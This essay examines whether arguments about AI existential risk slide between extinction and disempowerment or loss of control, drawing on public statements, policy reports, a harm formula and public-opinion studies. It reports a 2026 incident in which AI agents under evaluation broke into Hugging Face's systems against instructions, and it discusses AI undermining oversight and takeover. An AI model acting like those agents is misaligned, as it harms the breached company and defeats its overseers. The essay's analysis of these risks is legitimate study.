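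In arguments about AI, the phrase "existential risk" can change the claim being defended, because it covers both extinction and disempowerment. *Levels of Doom*, a forum essay, describes someone who worries mainly about extinction but frames the argument in terms of existential risk. Listeners may agree that the risk is real without accepting that anyone would die.

Shackel's motte-and-bailey analogy fits imperfectly here, because a motte is a claim that almost nobody doubts. Many people, including the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, doubt that AI will permanently disempower humanity, so a proponent who retreats to that claim still has a lot to prove.

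A critic who alleges a motte-and-bailey needs to show that a speaker asserts extinction to win attention and mentions disempowerment only to answer objections. Suppose a lecturer says that AI will kill everyone, a listener asks how it would kill herders in the Sahara, and the lecturer replies that "existential risk" includes losing control. This is a motte-and-bailey if the lecturer gives the same talk unchanged the following week, but if the next talk is about losing control, the lecturer has changed their mind. A single talk or article will rarely be enough to establish the charge, and Shackel later wrote on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that it is difficult to convict people of intellectual wrongs.

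Two people can also make different claims without either committing a fallacy. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if AI takes over, while Greenblatt thinks some people would probably survive, and they disagree in public. But audiences may hear the frightening claim from one person and a careful defense of the milder claim from another, and conclude that someone has defended the frightening one. Nobody has been dishonest, but people who benefit from the attention the extinction claim gets should still make clear whether they believe it.

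### What the public documents claim

Public statements are a good place to look for the stronger claim, since their writers choose words to win attention. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews the evidence for policymakers. The table compares these three documents with Yudkowsky and Soares's book and with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes that paper's summary.

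| Document | Outcome | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Extinction | It will happen if anyone builds superintelligence |
| Center for AI Safety | Extinction | The risk deserves priority; no probability given |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Disempowerment, loss of control and extinction, among others | These are concerns; extinction is "potential" |
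| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Loss of control, at worst with "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | Experts disagree about how likely it is |
| Kulveit and colleagues' paper | Disempowerment | A "substantial risk" |

Only the book predicts that everyone will die. Yudkowsky had made the same prediction earlier in *Time* magazine, writing that if people build a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die." *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes this passage. Yudkowsky and Soares may be wrong about extinction, but they haven't retreated from the prediction, and they defend it against people who think an AI would spare some humans.

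The 2023 statement names only extinction, but it is a much weaker claim than the book's title. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum announcement, the organizers hoped to bring "AI x-risk" further into the range of views people consider respectable. They didn't comment on the change from "extinction" to "x-risk", a broader term. That ambiguity could allow a motte-and-bailey, but it doesn't show that anyone used the broader term to escape an objection.

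The 2025 statement names both outcomes from the start. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes signatories who had different reasons for signing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited a significant chance of human extinction, while the actor Stephen Fry warned of a power "that we could neither understand nor control." The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both this statement, which names several dangers including extinction, and the 2023 one, which names only extinction.

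Bengio's more recent remarks come closer to changing the claim. His September 2026 speech to the United Nations (UN) Security Council, which he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, lists three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He never mentions extinction. This is evidence that his emphasis has changed, but very weak evidence that he retreated from the extinction claim to dodge objections. He wasn't answering an objection about extinction, and diplomats have their own reasons to care about the threats he chose.

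The weaker claim is also older than the 2023 statement. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk already covered more than extinction, and Carlsmith argued for permanent disempowerment in 2021. Kulveit and colleagues wrote later, but also made disempowerment their main claim from the start. So advocates can't have invented it to rescue the extinction claim, although an individual speaker could use it that way.

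### From disempowerment to loss of control

"Loss of control" can also hide a retreat, because people use it for outcomes much milder than permanent disempowerment. Three documents from 2026 define it differently:

- In a September brief, a UN panel of 40 experts defined it as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.
- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to AI systems that operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control."
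- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

A single program that ran out of control for an afternoon could meet the UN definition. Even the last definition includes temporary losses of control, where people regain it at great expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also restricts its discussion to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It treats "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI, as a separate subject, so gradual disempowerment is mostly outside that discussion.

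The difference matters for interpreting an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for loss of control occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. This is strong evidence that AI agents can act against instructions outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that humans will permanently lose the ability to decide their future, since people stopped the agents. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

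Pointing to the Hugging Face incident isn't enough to defend the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity, just as pointing to disempowerment isn't enough to defend the claim that AI will cause extinction. The incident supports one premise of the argument, but an advocate still has to explain why people wouldn't be able to stop later systems.

The word "disempowerment" can cause similar trouble because it covers two different futures. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* separates them much as Kulveit and colleagues separate relative and absolute disempowerment. The commenter expects that, more or less by default, humans will live well on less than 1 percent of the world's income, and finds that acceptable. The commenter thinks lasting poverty and oppression are less likely. An argument that shows only that one or the other will happen can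 leave readers expecting something terrible. Specifying which kind of disempowerment the argument supports would prevent this.

### Three tests of a fair restatement

People should be free to replace a claim they can't defend with one they can. A restatement is fair if it passes three tests:

1. The speaker concedes the stronger claim where the objection succeeds.
2. The arguments support the weaker claim directly.
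3. The recommended action follows from the weaker claim too.

Anyone who responds to an objection about extinction by defending the risk of disempowerment instead has to concede explicitly that the claim has changed. *Levels of Doom* suggests that objections to extinction "tend to miss the point" if they don't also work against disempowerment, at least for people who consider disempowerment a similarly serious problem. That is true of the overall case for worrying about AI, but a person who is told that everyone will die and replies that some people would survive is addressing the claim they heard. It is fair to answer that they may well be right, and that the survivors would have no power. The essay also favors keeping the two claims separate, because not everyone regards disempowerment as undesirable.

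Most arguments that AI could take over pass the second test easily, because in them humans lose control before anyone dies. Arguments about misuse fail it, so a proponent who began with terrorists using AI to design a pathogen needs a new argument to defend the risk of a takeover.

Greenblatt passes the first test. The subtitle of his notes for Redwood Research includes "literal human extinction seems unlikely", and he calls it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. He first wrote the notes to explain why he thought extinction *more* likely than someone else did, so he wasn't retreating under pressure. On the second test, the notes alone don't help a proponent, because they assume that misaligned AI has taken over. The reasons to expect a takeover must come from somewhere else.

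His position on the third test is that the share of people who die should hardly change what anyone does. In his view, it probably shouldn't alter a person's actions much whether they think a takeover has a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of causing extinction, because humanity would lose its power and most of its future either way. He limits this to "typical worldviews", and that limit is important. Let b again stand for how bad disempowerment with survivors would be compared with extinction, and let e be the chance that a takeover causes extinction. The harm of a takeover is then

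e + (1 − e)b

If b is 1, the harm is 1 for any value of e, and Greenblatt is right. If b is 0.1, the harm is 0.19 when e is 0.1 and 0.91 when e is 0.9, nearly five times as much.

Even a fivefold difference wouldn't affect every decision. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. For someone whose b is 0.1, this is worth as much as avoiding a 0.19 percent chance of extinction if e is 10 percent, or 0.91 percent if e is 90 percent. If the policy's downsides are as bad as a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, it is worth adopting in both cases. If they are as bad as a 0.3 percent chance, it is worth adopting only in the second, where a takeover would probably cause extinction. Greenblatt's view is therefore reasonable for precautions with fairly small downsides, such as testing and monitoring, but for those with large downsides it depends on a judgment about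 how bad disempowerment would be.

Some policies make sense only if an AI takeover would kill everyone. One could argue, for example, that governments should risk nuclear war to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because a nuclear war would leave survivors and a superintelligence wouldn't. If most people would survive a takeover, that comparison no longer holds. For people now alive, a nuclear war could easily be worse than living under AI rule. Someone who shares Parfit's concern for the long future might still prefer the war, since its survivors could rebuild and keep control. But that is a different argument, and anyone who makes it should say so openly instead of relying on the claim that everyone would die.

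A refuge for a few thousand people in a remote place might prevent extinction after a pandemic. But after an AI takeover, the people inside would have no more influence over civilization than the people outside, so a government worried about disempowerment would spend the money on something else.

A danger of losing control better supports the prohibition proposed in 2025, because its signatories want it to last until there is a scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably". A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, argues for a similar ban partly on the grounds that no state could control superintelligence and every state would lose its sovereignty. The commentary also cites the risk of extinction, but a government could reject that argument and still find the rest persuasive. However, a worldwide ban would be very costly, so it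 is one of the policies for which b matters.

The 2023 statement asks for much less, and its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't depend on extinction, since governments treat both as priorities even though neither is likely to kill everyone. If the statement had said "permanent loss of human control" instead of "extinction", most signatories would presumably have asked for the same thing.

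### The same error among skeptics

Skeptics can make the reverse mistake by refuting the extinction claim and then dismissing loss of control too. RAND's study is easy to misuse in this way. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us", because his team was interested only in complete human extinction. The team didn't study whether AI could defeat armies, capture governments, or keep billions of survivors from regaining power, so its findings don't show that people will stay in charge.

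Vermeer doesn't make that claim, but he does argue against shutting AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe", even extinction. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a shutdown only to prevent extinction, but it is incomplete for someone who fears permanent disempowerment, because a more likely harm might justify giving up more of the benefits. His recommendation to invest in AI safety research is more robust. He makes it even to people who don't accept the extinction argument, since responsible development also reduces less severe harms.

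The three tests apply to skeptics with little change. A skeptic should specify which claim the objection defeats, offer a separate argument against the weaker claim, and check that any advice to carry on as before doesn't rest only on the claim that humanity will survive. Many skeptics pass these tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts who think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Either objection, if correct, would count against a takeover as much as against extinction.

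Members of the public often give reasons that are harder to interpret. Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the 2023 statement, and 59 percent agreed with it. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 23.4 percent of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it might pose other risks. Only 8.8 percent of this group argued that AI would remain under human control. This difference may mean that some people object specifically to the claim about extinction, but it may also reflect the wording of the statement, which mentioned extinction but not control.

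People who welcome the replacement of humans by AI have their own motte-and-bailey. *Levels of Doom* describes someone who wants superintelligence for its own sake but defends it in public as a source of abundance and stability. Such a person may consider human disempowerment unimportant, and a listener who wanted only the abundance could end up supporting an outcome they would have rejected.

### Whether the wording changes belief or concern

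The charge depends on "extinction" getting more attention than "loss of control" would. An experiment could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same message with only that phrase changed. A search found no such experiments, although several studies have similar designs.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

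This is decent evidence that extinction warnings are a poor way to get Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative, but it doesn't show that people disbelieve the warnings. Someone can accept that AI might end humanity and still find a message about jobs more compelling. The method also only compares messages with one another, and because loss of control wasn't a separate theme, the results don't show whether it would have done better.

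A larger experiment gave more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's dangers. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but people worried more about present harms such as job loss, bias and disinformation. This experiment also compares catastrophe with everyday harm, rather than one kind of catastrophe with another.

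Focus groups suggest that evidence may matter more than wording. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The July script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described the Hugging Face incident instead, and Engagious found a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

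These were small group discussions, and the script changed in other ways between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. In the first round, participants who worried about catastrophe and those who didn't all supported the six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. If that holds more widely, advocates of such measures have little need for the extinction claim.

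Measuring how wording affects agreement requires an experiment, because other differences between separate polls could easily hide the effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two surveys that used the exact wording of the 2023 statement. In a July 2023 poll, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

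Two other figures are not comparable, for the same reason. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people were concerned about loss of control. Thinking an outcome is likely is very different from being concerned about it, and the polls covered different people at different times.

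Jain's poll casts doubt on the idea that the risk of extinction gets voters' attention. Only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. The poll can't show whether voters would have cared more about losing control.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could tell one group that AI might cause human extinction, another that humans might permanently lose control of their future to AI, and a third both. They could then ask participants how likely they thought each outcome was, how much it worried them, and which policies they supported. The researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 60 to 65 percent.
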